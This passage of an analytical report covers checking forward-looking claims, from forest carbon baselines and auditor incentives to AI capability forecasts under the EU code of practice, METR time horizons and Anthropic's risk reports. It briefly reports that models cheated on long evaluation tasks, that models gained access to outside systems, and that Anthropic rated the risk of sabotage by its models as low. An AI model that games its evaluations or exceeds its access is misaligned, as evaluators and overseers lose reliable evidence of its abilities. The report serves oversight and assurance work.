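Some critics blame the satellite data, because researchers used global maps of forest cover while projects trained their own maps on local conditions. If the global maps missed deforestation in the comparison areas, they would understate the projects' benefits. Swinfield and colleagues found that in 36 project areas, a widely used global map showed more deforestation than the projects' own maps, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. The difference was no longer significant under a narrower definition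 of deforestation. They could not repeat the test in the reference areas, because projects rarely reported deforestation there.

Other critics argue that the researchers overlooked local threats. A developer may choose a forest because it has heard that settlers are about to arrive. Comparison forests with similar slope, elevation and remoteness may face no such threat, which would make the project look ineffective.

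This objection is strong in principle. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how large such a hidden threat would have to be to explain the over-crediting. The 23 projects with suitable data had together claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated, although five had claimed less than the estimate.

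Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues then considered a hidden factor as strongly linked to deforestation and to the choice of project sites as remoteness, the strongest factor they could measure. Such a factor would bring only five more projects into line with their claims, leaving 13 that had claimed too much. A factor three times as strong would still leave six that had claimed too much. The study's title slightly overstates the result, since a factor twice as strong as remoteness would justify the claims of 15 of the 23 projects. But they say nobody has identified a factor that strong.

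Estimates for individual projects also differ between studies. Probst and colleagues compared two sets of estimates for the same 26 forest projects. One set implied that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other 18.5%, and the project-level results had a correlation of only 0.4. This is a good reason not to condemn a particular project on the basis of one study, but both estimates for the credits as a whole are very low.

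The research groups also overlap, since West and Guizar-Coutiño co-wrote the 2026 synthesis, which includes their own earlier evaluations. The synthesis is therefore less independent of the earlier work than its use of six sources suggests, although one of the six is the separate study by Tang and colleagues.

### Why the baselines were too high

The criteria were permissive. Only three of the four methods that these projects used limited how different a reference area could be from the project. Developers could also choose between methods and, within a method, often between a historical average and several kinds of model. The ten-year baselines added to the problem because they did not adjust when the threats to a forest changed.

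Developers then made choices that raised the baseline. Swinfield and colleagues found that reference areas were generally easier to reach than project areas and initially had less forest, both signs of a higher risk of deforestation. In one Peruvian project, the average travel time to healthcare, a measure of remoteness, was 25.5 hours from the project area and 13.8 hours from the reference area. For most projects, another approved method or different settings could have produced a more credible baseline.

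They also tried to measure how much each choice contributed to the excess in 17 projects with enough data. The reference areas accounted for about 57% of the excess and the predictive models for about 78%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the projects' own maps detected less deforestation, which partly offset the other errors. The sample is small and the split is very uncertain, but the main errors appear to have been in the assumptions that validators had reviewed.

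West and colleagues suggest that some developers inflated their baselines to sell more credits, but that others may simply have extrapolated from alarming past trends that no longer applied.

It is harder to tell how much weak checking contributed. A validator who accepts a poor reference area may have missed a breach of the rules or correctly found that the area met them. The clearest evidence of bad checking comes from rice-growing projects, where Verra suspended four auditors involved in 37 projects. For the forest projects, Verra blames its older methods and says the critics' sources do not identify the auditors' performance as the problem.

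The outcome studies also include only credits that passed the checks. Verra says its staff frequently find problems in audits and then refuse credits or reduce their number. Auditors may have persuaded developers to lower some baselines before anyone else saw them. Researchers have no unaudited projects for comparison, so they cannot say how much worse the credits would have been without the checks.

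### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

The remaining possible explanation is that clients pay the auditors who check their baselines. An auditor who rejects a baseline may lose the client to a more lenient auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a randomised trial of pollution audits run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

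Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire auditors, who were supposed to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year. The going price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them. The trial covered 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

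- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they linked the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

In 29% of audits under the old system, the auditor falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

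Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the old arrangement was corrupting auditors who could do honest work. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the new payment from that of the repeat measurements. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

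More scrutiny without a change in incentives may achieve less. In a second part of the trial, the regulator's inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of twice. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the trial's funders, gives the preliminary result that inspectors found more violations but pollution did not fall significantly.

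In the trial, a second team could remeasure a chimney's pollution, usually within a couple of weeks, and check whether the auditor had reported it truthfully. Nobody can measure a forest as it would have been without the project. The findings may therefore apply better to verifying a forest's losses than to validating its baseline, and better to an AI auditor who repeats a test than to one who reviews a forecast.

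A registry could pay a second validator to build a baseline without seeing the developer's figure. A large gap between the two baselines would show how much depended on the developer's choices, but not which baseline was right. Changing who pays would not be enough by itself, because even an honest validator would have to apply the permissive rules.

### Can auditing repair the market?

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Cynthia Giles, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argued in *Science* in July 2025 that auditors cannot guarantee carbon credits while project developers choose and pay the auditors. REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reprints their answers to two critics. Coglianese and Giles believe that even well-meaning auditors suffer from self-serving bias, a largely unconscious tendency to interpret evidence in a client's favour.

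This bias is likely to be stronger where the evidence is ambiguous. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) notes that auditors have to judge matters such as additionality, which they usually cannot measure directly. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles says she counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. If an auditor gives the client a small benefit of the doubt each time, the combined effect can be large even if no single decision looks unreasonable.

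Coglianese and Giles examined 95 Verra projects already known to have received too many credits. They found that 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors had taken part in at least one of the projects' 305 audits, and concluded that the problem went beyond a few bad firms.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 305 audits spread among them, most active auditors might appear in the list even if a few had made nearly all the serious mistakes. Developers had paid every auditor in the sample, so it also cannot show that being paid by developers caused the failures. The Gujarat trial and research from other industries provide stronger evidence against developer payment.

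Verra objects that the 95 projects are failures selected from almost 2,500 and that some involved alleged fraud by the developer. By its own count, four auditors carried out most of the validations in which it has identified problems. Coglianese and Giles reply that they never presented the sample as typical, and that buyers received undeserved credits whatever the cause. The reply is fair, but the problem of developers deceiving auditors needs a different remedy from the problem of auditors being too lenient.

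Verra also defends the payment system by noting that companies pay for their own financial audits and food safety inspections, and asks who else would. In Gujarat, a central fund paid the auditors. Verra's stronger point is that forest projects vary too much for anyone to fix the price of an audit in advance, whereas the plants in Gujarat needed broadly similar measurements. A registry could deal with this by setting several fee levels, or by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer for the auditor's time.

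The auditors' trade association, IAVVB, replied that its members check whether projects follow the methods and the registry's rules, and that the registry is responsible for issuing credits. This may accurately describe the job, but ISO defines validation more broadly, to include checking whether the assumptions are reasonable. IAVVB's account also contradicts how others have sold the credits. Coglianese and Giles quote claims that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real". This is another example of the expectation gap, and buyers bore the cost.

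### New baselines

Verra has changed its baselines and its supervision of auditors, though project developers still choose and pay the auditors. In 2024 Verra began scoring auditors on consistency and accuracy, and those who score badly must improve or risk suspension.

The larger change came on 27 November 2023, when Verra published a new forest method, VM0048. According to Third World Network, Verra now manages baseline setting itself. Independent data providers calculate the average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a state or province, over the previous five or six years. Developers can no longer choose a convenient reference area, and the data providers have no direct financial stake in the number of credits.

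Swinfield and colleagues welcome these changes but think they don't go far enough, because the new baselines still assume that the future will resemble the recent past. In jurisdictions without these schemes, deforestation has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. If governments and developers join mainly when they expect deforestation to fall anyway, the errors will again produce too many credits. VM0048 also uses predictive models to divide the jurisdiction's baseline among projects, and such models were a major source of error in the older methods.

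They would prefer registries to replace the prediction with a comparison made afterwards, using similar forests outside the project. Developers would not wait longer for their credits, because registries already issue them only after measuring the project's forest, but developers would be less certain how many credits they will receive. Some newer methods for tree planting and forest management already use this kind of comparison.

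Comparisons made afterwards can also be wrong. West and colleagues warn that suitable comparison forests may not exist, and that someone could damage the comparison forests to make a project look better. But an auditor could check such a comparison against observed deforestation, which no validator could do with the old baselines.

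## Forecasts of AI capabilities under the EU code of practice

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than the old forest baselines were. If a developer expects to have a model capable of serious cyberattacks within 18 months, testers can examine its models then to see whether any has that capability.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make forecasts of this kind. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced models on the market. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

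### What a signatory has to forecast

Each signatory writes a safety framework that defines a series of tiers, a form of capability threshold, for each systemic risk. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable, to be based on what models can do, and to include at least one that the developer's model has not yet reached.

Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), requires a signatory to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. For example, a developer whose best model is in its second tier for cyberattacks would estimate when it will have one in the third.

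The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, for example a 20% chance by next June and a 60% chance by the following June. The signatory may use surveys, combined forecasts from several sources, and estimates it has produced with other developers. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

The code requires every signatory to set tiers, and therefore to give a forecast, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. For other risks, a signatory may use a different test of acceptability if tiers are unsuitable, in which case it does not have to give a forecast.

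The duty applies from the time a developer has the model, which can be months before it sells access. An assurer would therefore need to know about unfinished training runs and models that only the developer's staff use, rather than rely on release dates.

The code requires what ISAE 3400 calls a forecast. A developer that writes "if current trends continue, we will reach the next tier in 2028" has made a projection, and meets the requirement only if it also expects the trends to continue. But the code doesn't limit how wide the forecast range can be. A developer could honestly answer "between one and ten years", which would not help anyone decide when stronger safeguards have to be ready.

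Several other measures also concern the future:

| Measure | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | Reassess its framework at least every 12 months, considering how it expects to develop and use models over the next 12 months |
| 3.5 | Use its best efforts to gather information for the timelines while monitoring models already on the market |
| 4.1 | Apply a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past |
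| 4.2 | Act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable |
| 7.2 | State the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold |
| 7.3 | Describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ |

Under Measure 4.2, a developer that expects to cross a threshold soon may have to strengthen its safeguards or restrict a model now. It therefore has a reason to forecast a later date.

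### Who sees the forecast and who checks it

Measure 1.4 requires a signatory to give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it. The public may see much less, because Measure 10.2 requires a published summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the signatory may remove sensitive commercial information. That could easily include a developer's forecast of when its models will reach the next dangerous capability.

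The code does not require independent review of the forecast. Measure 8.1 provides for internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance that the developer's risk processes are adequate, which could include the forecasting process. Measure 3.5 gives independent evaluators access to models on the market, so they can test whether a model has reached a tier, but they have no right to see how the developer forecast the next tier.

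The AI Office could check the forecasts itself. When the code appeared, the experts who had led the drafting warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI, and they recommended a foresight unit. The Office now does some of this work. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November. The Office could also compare forecasts from several developers and ask why one expects to reach a similar tier two years later than another.

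### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over these developers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice. If these are insufficient, the Office can request information or access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

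A developer would probably not be fined just because its forecast was wrong, since the code acknowledges that information about future developments is subject to change. Misleading the Office is riskier. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers can be fined under Article 101 for incomplete or misleading answers to a request under Article 91. A developer that gave the Office a forecast of 2029 while its research managers were planning for 2027 could be at serious risk of a fine, whichever date turned out to be right.

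According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes requests to the two companies after their models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. The Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. The Commission said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use, and did not mention forecasts.

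Monitoring models in use may still produce evidence for the forecast timelines, which Measure 3.5 requires it to inform. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office and the signatories discussed how information on real-world use could supplement tests done before release.

### What developers publish

Published frameworks mostly explain what a developer will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR's list of their common elements includes when to run tests, how to bring out a model's full abilities and when to halt development, but not when the developer expects to cross the threshold.

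The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared developers' frameworks with the code in November 2025. It covered eight developers and listed a framework for five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's version dated from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. Both came before the Commission published the final code, so they are weak evidence of how signatories carry out the forecasting duty. A signatory can also meet the duty in the version it sends to the AI Office and leave the timeline out of the public one.

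### METR's time horizon

The best-known way to forecast AI capabilities is to extrapolate the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. A review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the example of speeding up a Python program, which takes a specialist about eight hours. A model that succeeds in half its attempts at such tasks has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, though it may finish them much faster than the specialist.

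METR gives models software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take humans, and fits a curve to the models' successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Both the human times and the models' success rates are estimates.

METR now estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. Metavert explains in *METR Benchmarking* that METR first reported about 14.5 hours but corrected an error in its statistical method on 3 March. Several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have no published time horizon. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity can delay measurements or cause it to skip a release. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg charts METR's results for 26 models, the latest from April 2026.

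The doubling time is the number of months in which the time horizon doubles. METR originally estimated it at seven months, using models since 2019. Its current fit for the period after 2023 is 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. These figures imply very different yearly growth:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 104 days | 11.4 times |
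| 129 days | 7.1 times |
| 158 days | 5.0 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times |

According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's update shows that time horizons have grown roughly tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every 3.6 months. But the article predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes part of the recent speed to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers cannot keep increasing reinforcement learning's share of their computing power at that rate once the share is large.

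### From a trend to a date

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, a developer can calculate when it will reach a threshold:

Months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

In this invented case, a developer's best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the developer sets its next tier at 160 hours, about a month of full-time human work. To reach that tier, the horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 doublings.

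With a doubling time of 4 months: 4 × 3.32 = 13.3 months

With a doubling time of 7 months: 7 × 3.32 = 23.3 months

An assurer can check this arithmetic quickly. The two answers differ by ten months only because they use different trends, and a developer could defend either trend by pointing to METR's work. If it chose the seven-month trend because the later date gave it more time, an assurer would want to know why it had rejected the faster recent trend.

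METR's confidence interval covers only part of this uncertainty. In the same case, the interval of 104 to 158 days gives a range of about 11 to 17 months, which excludes the slower estimate of 23 months. The interval reflects how precisely METR can fit one trend to its data, but not the possibility that the trend will change.

### Which assumptions matter

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with results rounded to whole months. In the last row, the model must succeed 80% of the time, and its horizon at that success rate is assumed to be a fifth as long, or 3.2 hours.

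| Assumption | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Original case: from 16 to 160 hours | 13 | 23 |
| The current horizon is really 12 hours | 15 | 26 |
| Danger begins at 80 hours | 9 | 16 |
| Danger begins at 320 hours | 17 | 30 |
| The model must succeed 80% of the time | 23 | 40 |

The forecast date is not very sensitive to errors in the current horizon. METR's correction of Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 to 12 hours would move the date by only one or two months, because the formula depends on the ratio of the two horizons rather than their difference.

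Out-of-date measurements can matter more. Suppose a developer prepares its forecast in December 2026 and its last measured model reached a horizon of 12 hours in February. If the horizon has doubled every 129 days since then, its newest model's horizon is about 60 hours. If it has doubled every seven months, the figure is about 32. The developer would have to estimate its current horizon as well as forecast its future one. It could avoid this by measuring its newest model, and an assurer should expect it to.

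Measurement also becomes less reliable for long tasks, which matter most here. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that its figures for how long they take humans are more often guesses. Models also cheat, and according to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If a model appears to succeed on half of such tasks, counting those runs as failures would reduce its success rate to about 42%.

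If cheating raised every model's horizon by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change. But if newer models cheat more, the trend looks faster than it is. To check for this, the assurer could read a random sample of successful runs from an old model and a new one, which would take much less work than repeating the tests.

Choosing the success rate is harder. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them is not closing. A company that wants a model to run its accounts may need a success rate far above 80%, while a criminal may need much less. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The real figure is probably lower because failed attempts may alert the defenders, but a model can still be dangerous well before its success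 rate reaches 50%.

### From task length to danger

The most significant assumption is that models become dangerous once their time horizon reaches 160 hours. METR's tasks come from software work, so they may be a reasonable guide to whether a model can automate AI research or find weaknesses in computer systems. They provide much less evidence on whether it can manipulate voters or help someone make a biological weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skills.

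Even in software, a model may do well on METR's tasks and badly in a real company. Test tasks usually have clear instructions and a way to score the result. In a real attack, the target's staff may notice and respond. METR's results could also understate the risk, because a model with a short time horizon could do serious harm if a skilled person divided the work into small pieces for it.

A developer could test the assumption by giving several generations of its models both METR's tasks and a realistic simulation of the dangerous activity. If models with longer time horizons consistently did better in the simulation, the assurer would have some basis for accepting the assumption. Without such evidence, the assurer could accept a forecast of a model's time horizon but not a claim about when the model becomes dangerous.

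The forecast would be easier to assure if a developer defined its tier directly as a 160-hour horizon. But the assurer would then have to assess whether the tier was a suitable criterion, and under Measure 4.1 the developer has to justify how its tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI models would reach on several tests by June 2022. He reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

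In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field gave it an 8.6% chance. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

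More recent forecasters knew about these misses and still underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had predicted a median best time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. The older trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, so the prediction already allowed for some acceleration. Within a couple of months, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, so one more doubling by December would reach the median. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days, it would end the year at about 70 hours.

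In August 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted when Google would release its next leading model. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October, five months before the date by which FutureSearch had given a release only a 10% chance. Argon entered ninth in an independent ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. FutureSearch then expected a Gemini model to lead that ranking around November 2027, but another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place 12 days later. Google had opened Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis announced the result on 28 October.

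Even with a good forecaster, about one event in ten should happen before the forecast's 10th percentile. Famous misses also attract more attention than accurate forecasts. The record is therefore too imprecise for a developer to work out how many months to subtract from its estimate. But all the errors described here are in the same direction, and an assurer who saw that pattern in a company's past sales forecasts would expect management to adjust for it. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory's safety margin to take into account the accuracy of similar assessments, so the assurer has a reason to raise the subject.

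Forecasting a dangerous capability too late is also worse than forecasting it too early. A developer that forecasts the capability for 2027 will have prepared its safeguards too early if it arrives in 2028, but may have a dangerous model without adequate safeguards if it arrives in 2026. The assurer should therefore focus mostly on the early end of the forecast range and look for evidence that the developer could cross the threshold even sooner.

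### Google DeepMind's capability index

A developer has evidence that outside forecasters lack, because it can test unreleased models and measure all its models in the same way. Google DeepMind keeps an internal index of its models' capabilities. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the index had risen at a steady rate and that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend. The company attributed Argon's score to more computing power and organisational investment.

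If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, the doubling time will shorten, and a forecast that assumes a constant rate will predict new capabilities too late. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

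One score above the trend is difficult to interpret. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year and the trend now stands at 100, so it will reach the threshold of 130 in three years. A new model scores 105. If extra computing power caused a one-time jump and the index keeps rising by 10 points a year, it will reach the threshold in two and a half years. If the company will keep adding computing power and the index now rises by 15 points a year, it will get there in one year and eight months.

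The assurer cannot decide between these cases from the index, but it can check approved budgets and chip orders to see whether the company plans to repeat the increase. It would also have to find out which tests make up the index and whether the company has changed them, since replacing tests on which models already score near the maximum with harder ones could alter the slope.

The assurer should also compare the finding with what the company's managers say elsewhere. In an interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The two statements may be compatible, because conditions may have changed after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant faster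 releases, while the report was about research as a whole. But a developer that assumed no acceleration in its forecast and credited acceleration in interviews would have to explain the difference.

The choice of comparison also matters, since Argon was above Google's own trend but ninth in the outside ranking. A forecast under Measure 1.1 concerns the developer's own models, so the developer's rank among competitors is mostly irrelevant. Rankings become useful if the developer expects to copy methods that a competitor has already shown to work.

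### OpenAI's research intern goal

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company "may totally fail" to achieve them.

The goals Altman announced are targets, because he said what OpenAI was trying to build without giving a probability of success. As with a net zero target, an assurer could have checked in 2025 whether the company had really adopted the goals and assigned staff and computing power to them, but missing the date would not make the announcement false.

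Altman's announcement did not include a test for whether OpenAI has met the first goal, or define an intern. An intern might be a system that runs experiments a researcher has designed, or one that takes a vague question and returns a usable result a week later. A company that chooses the test after the deadline can choose one that its system passes. OpenAI could have made the goal easy to verify by publishing, in 2025, a set of research tasks and the share that the system had to complete without help.

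A target can still be evidence for a forecast. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. If a developer aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and has a tier for that ability, its forecast for the tier should be consistent with the goal. The developer might expect to miss the goal by two years, but it would have to explain why.

Developers may also have reasons to skew their forecasts differently for different audiences. Forecasting an early date for powerful AI can attract investors and staff, while forecasting a late one can postpone expensive safeguards. An assurer who sees the investor presentation, the hiring plan and the forecast for the AI Office is well placed to notice if the dates differ.

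### What an assurer could conclude, and for how long

An assurer could give the invented developer with the 16-hour model a positive opinion that management had calculated the dates correctly from its assumptions. The assurer could probably also give limited assurance that the assumed doubling time and starting horizon provide a reasonable basis for a forecast of the time horizon. The developer would need to have measured its newest model, used a range that includes both trends or justified leaving one out, and disclosed how far each assumption moves the date.

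If the developer published "about 23 months" without mentioning that the recent trend gives 13 months, the assurer should give a qualified or adverse opinion, as it would for a profit forecast with the same omission.

Even for limited assurance, an assurer should not accept a claim that the model will become dangerous in 13 to 23 months unless the developer has evidence connecting the time horizon to the danger. For biological weapons and manipulation, the time horizon alone seems unlikely ever to be enough.

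The two trends show how quickly the reasonable basis that ISAE 3400 requires would weaken for a model that starts at 16 hours:

| Months ahead | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29 hours | 45 hours |
| 12 | 52 hours | 128 hours |
| 24 | 172 hours | 1,024 hours |

After six months, the faster trend gives a horizon about one and a half times as long as the slower one. After two years, it is six times as long, and the possible horizons range from about a month to half a year of full-time human work. Six months is also the period for which developers must describe their plans under Measure 7.3, so some of the evidence should already exist.

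A period of six to twelve months therefore seems defensible for a forecast with limited assurance. This is shorter than the 13 months that even the faster trend gives in the invented case, but the assurer could still examine the useful claim that the developer does not expect to cross the threshold within the next six months and that its evidence supports this. Beyond twelve months, the developer could still publish its estimate to meet the code, but an assurer should treat the extrapolation as a projection that depends on the trend continuing.

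The assurance report would also need an expiry date, and the developer should have to return to the assurer before that date if a new model scored above the forecast range. Measure 1.3 already requires a signatory to reassess its framework when a model has developed, or is likely to develop, materially changed capabilities. If the signatory then raises the tier's threshold from 160 to 320 hours, it must record the change and the reason in a changelog, so an assurer can still compare the old forecast with the old threshold.

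## Anthropic's risk reports and safety roadmap

Under the EU code, developers can share most of their forecasts with only the AI Office. Anthropic publishes many of its forecasts under a voluntary policy, along with its reasons for thinking its safeguards are adequate. The current version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Under this policy, Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals, and Risk Reports, in which it rates the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe.

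### What Anthropic promises in each document

| | Policy | Roadmap | Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Capability thresholds, recommendations for the whole industry, and rules for the other two documents | Goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy | Risk ratings, the evidence for them, and reasons for continuing |
| How firm it is | The board can change it | Public goals, "not hard commitments" | Anthropic will keep to the practices it describes or report noteworthy changes |
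| Updates | Five versions between February and July 2026 | When Anthropic meets or changes a goal | Every three to six months |
| Required outside review | A roughly yearly check that Anthropic followed its main procedures | None | Only in limited cases |

The yearly check is the closest to ordinary assurance, but it covers procedures and not whether the models are safe.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, decide whether too much is missing. The Trust can also request a review. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

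A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also happens if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the computing power and efficiency behind AI normally grow ninefold in a year, they would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

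In July Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only kept progress from slowing down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old speed without the tools, but continues at the old speed with them. The tools have doubled the pace, yet the threshold is not crossed. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the same threshold determines when outsiders must review the reports, so the change could also postpone that review.

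Anthropic had already revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in May. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" people make them, and it now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The models may therefore have crossed the old one.

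The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026) expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. Anthropic disclosed both changes in its changelog, so readers can at least see them. An assurer could also ask Anthropic to report results against both the old and new thresholds in its first report after a change.

### Facts, forecasts, commitments and targets

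Anthropic mixes several kinds of statement in these documents:

| What Anthropic has stated | Kind of statement | What an assurer could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Its stronger protections include filters that work in real time | Present fact | Whether the filters are running wherever people use the models |
| The risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons is "very low but not negligible" (February 2026) | Estimate | The evidence and the reasoning |
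| It hopes and expects its current protections to remain sufficient | Forecast | The assumptions behind it |
| AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027 | Forecast without a probability | The trend and data behind it |
| It will delay development if it clearly leads with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Conditional commitment | Whether the board adopted it and who decides that the condition applies |
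| It will keep central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027 | Target | Whether it intends to do this and has the means |

The 2027 forecast would be hard to check even afterwards, because "plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance. Anthropic would not be wrong whether or not the capability arrived.

In one passage of the roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today. It also makes a forecast, saying that it hopes and expects the protections to remain sufficient, but adds the disclaimer that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". An assurer could examine the promise by comparing the protections at two dates. The disclaimer is honest, but it means that Anthropic does not guarantee how well the protections will work, which is what readers care about most.

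The roadmap also contains an outdated rating. Under a heading about "today's capabilities", dated 22 February 2026, Anthropic calls the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models very low. In August it raised its rating for this kind of risk to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic revised other parts of the roadmap in October, but not this rating. A careful reader could tell from the date that the rating is old, but an assurer checking for conflicts between a company's documents would ask for a correction.

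### What must stay true until the next report

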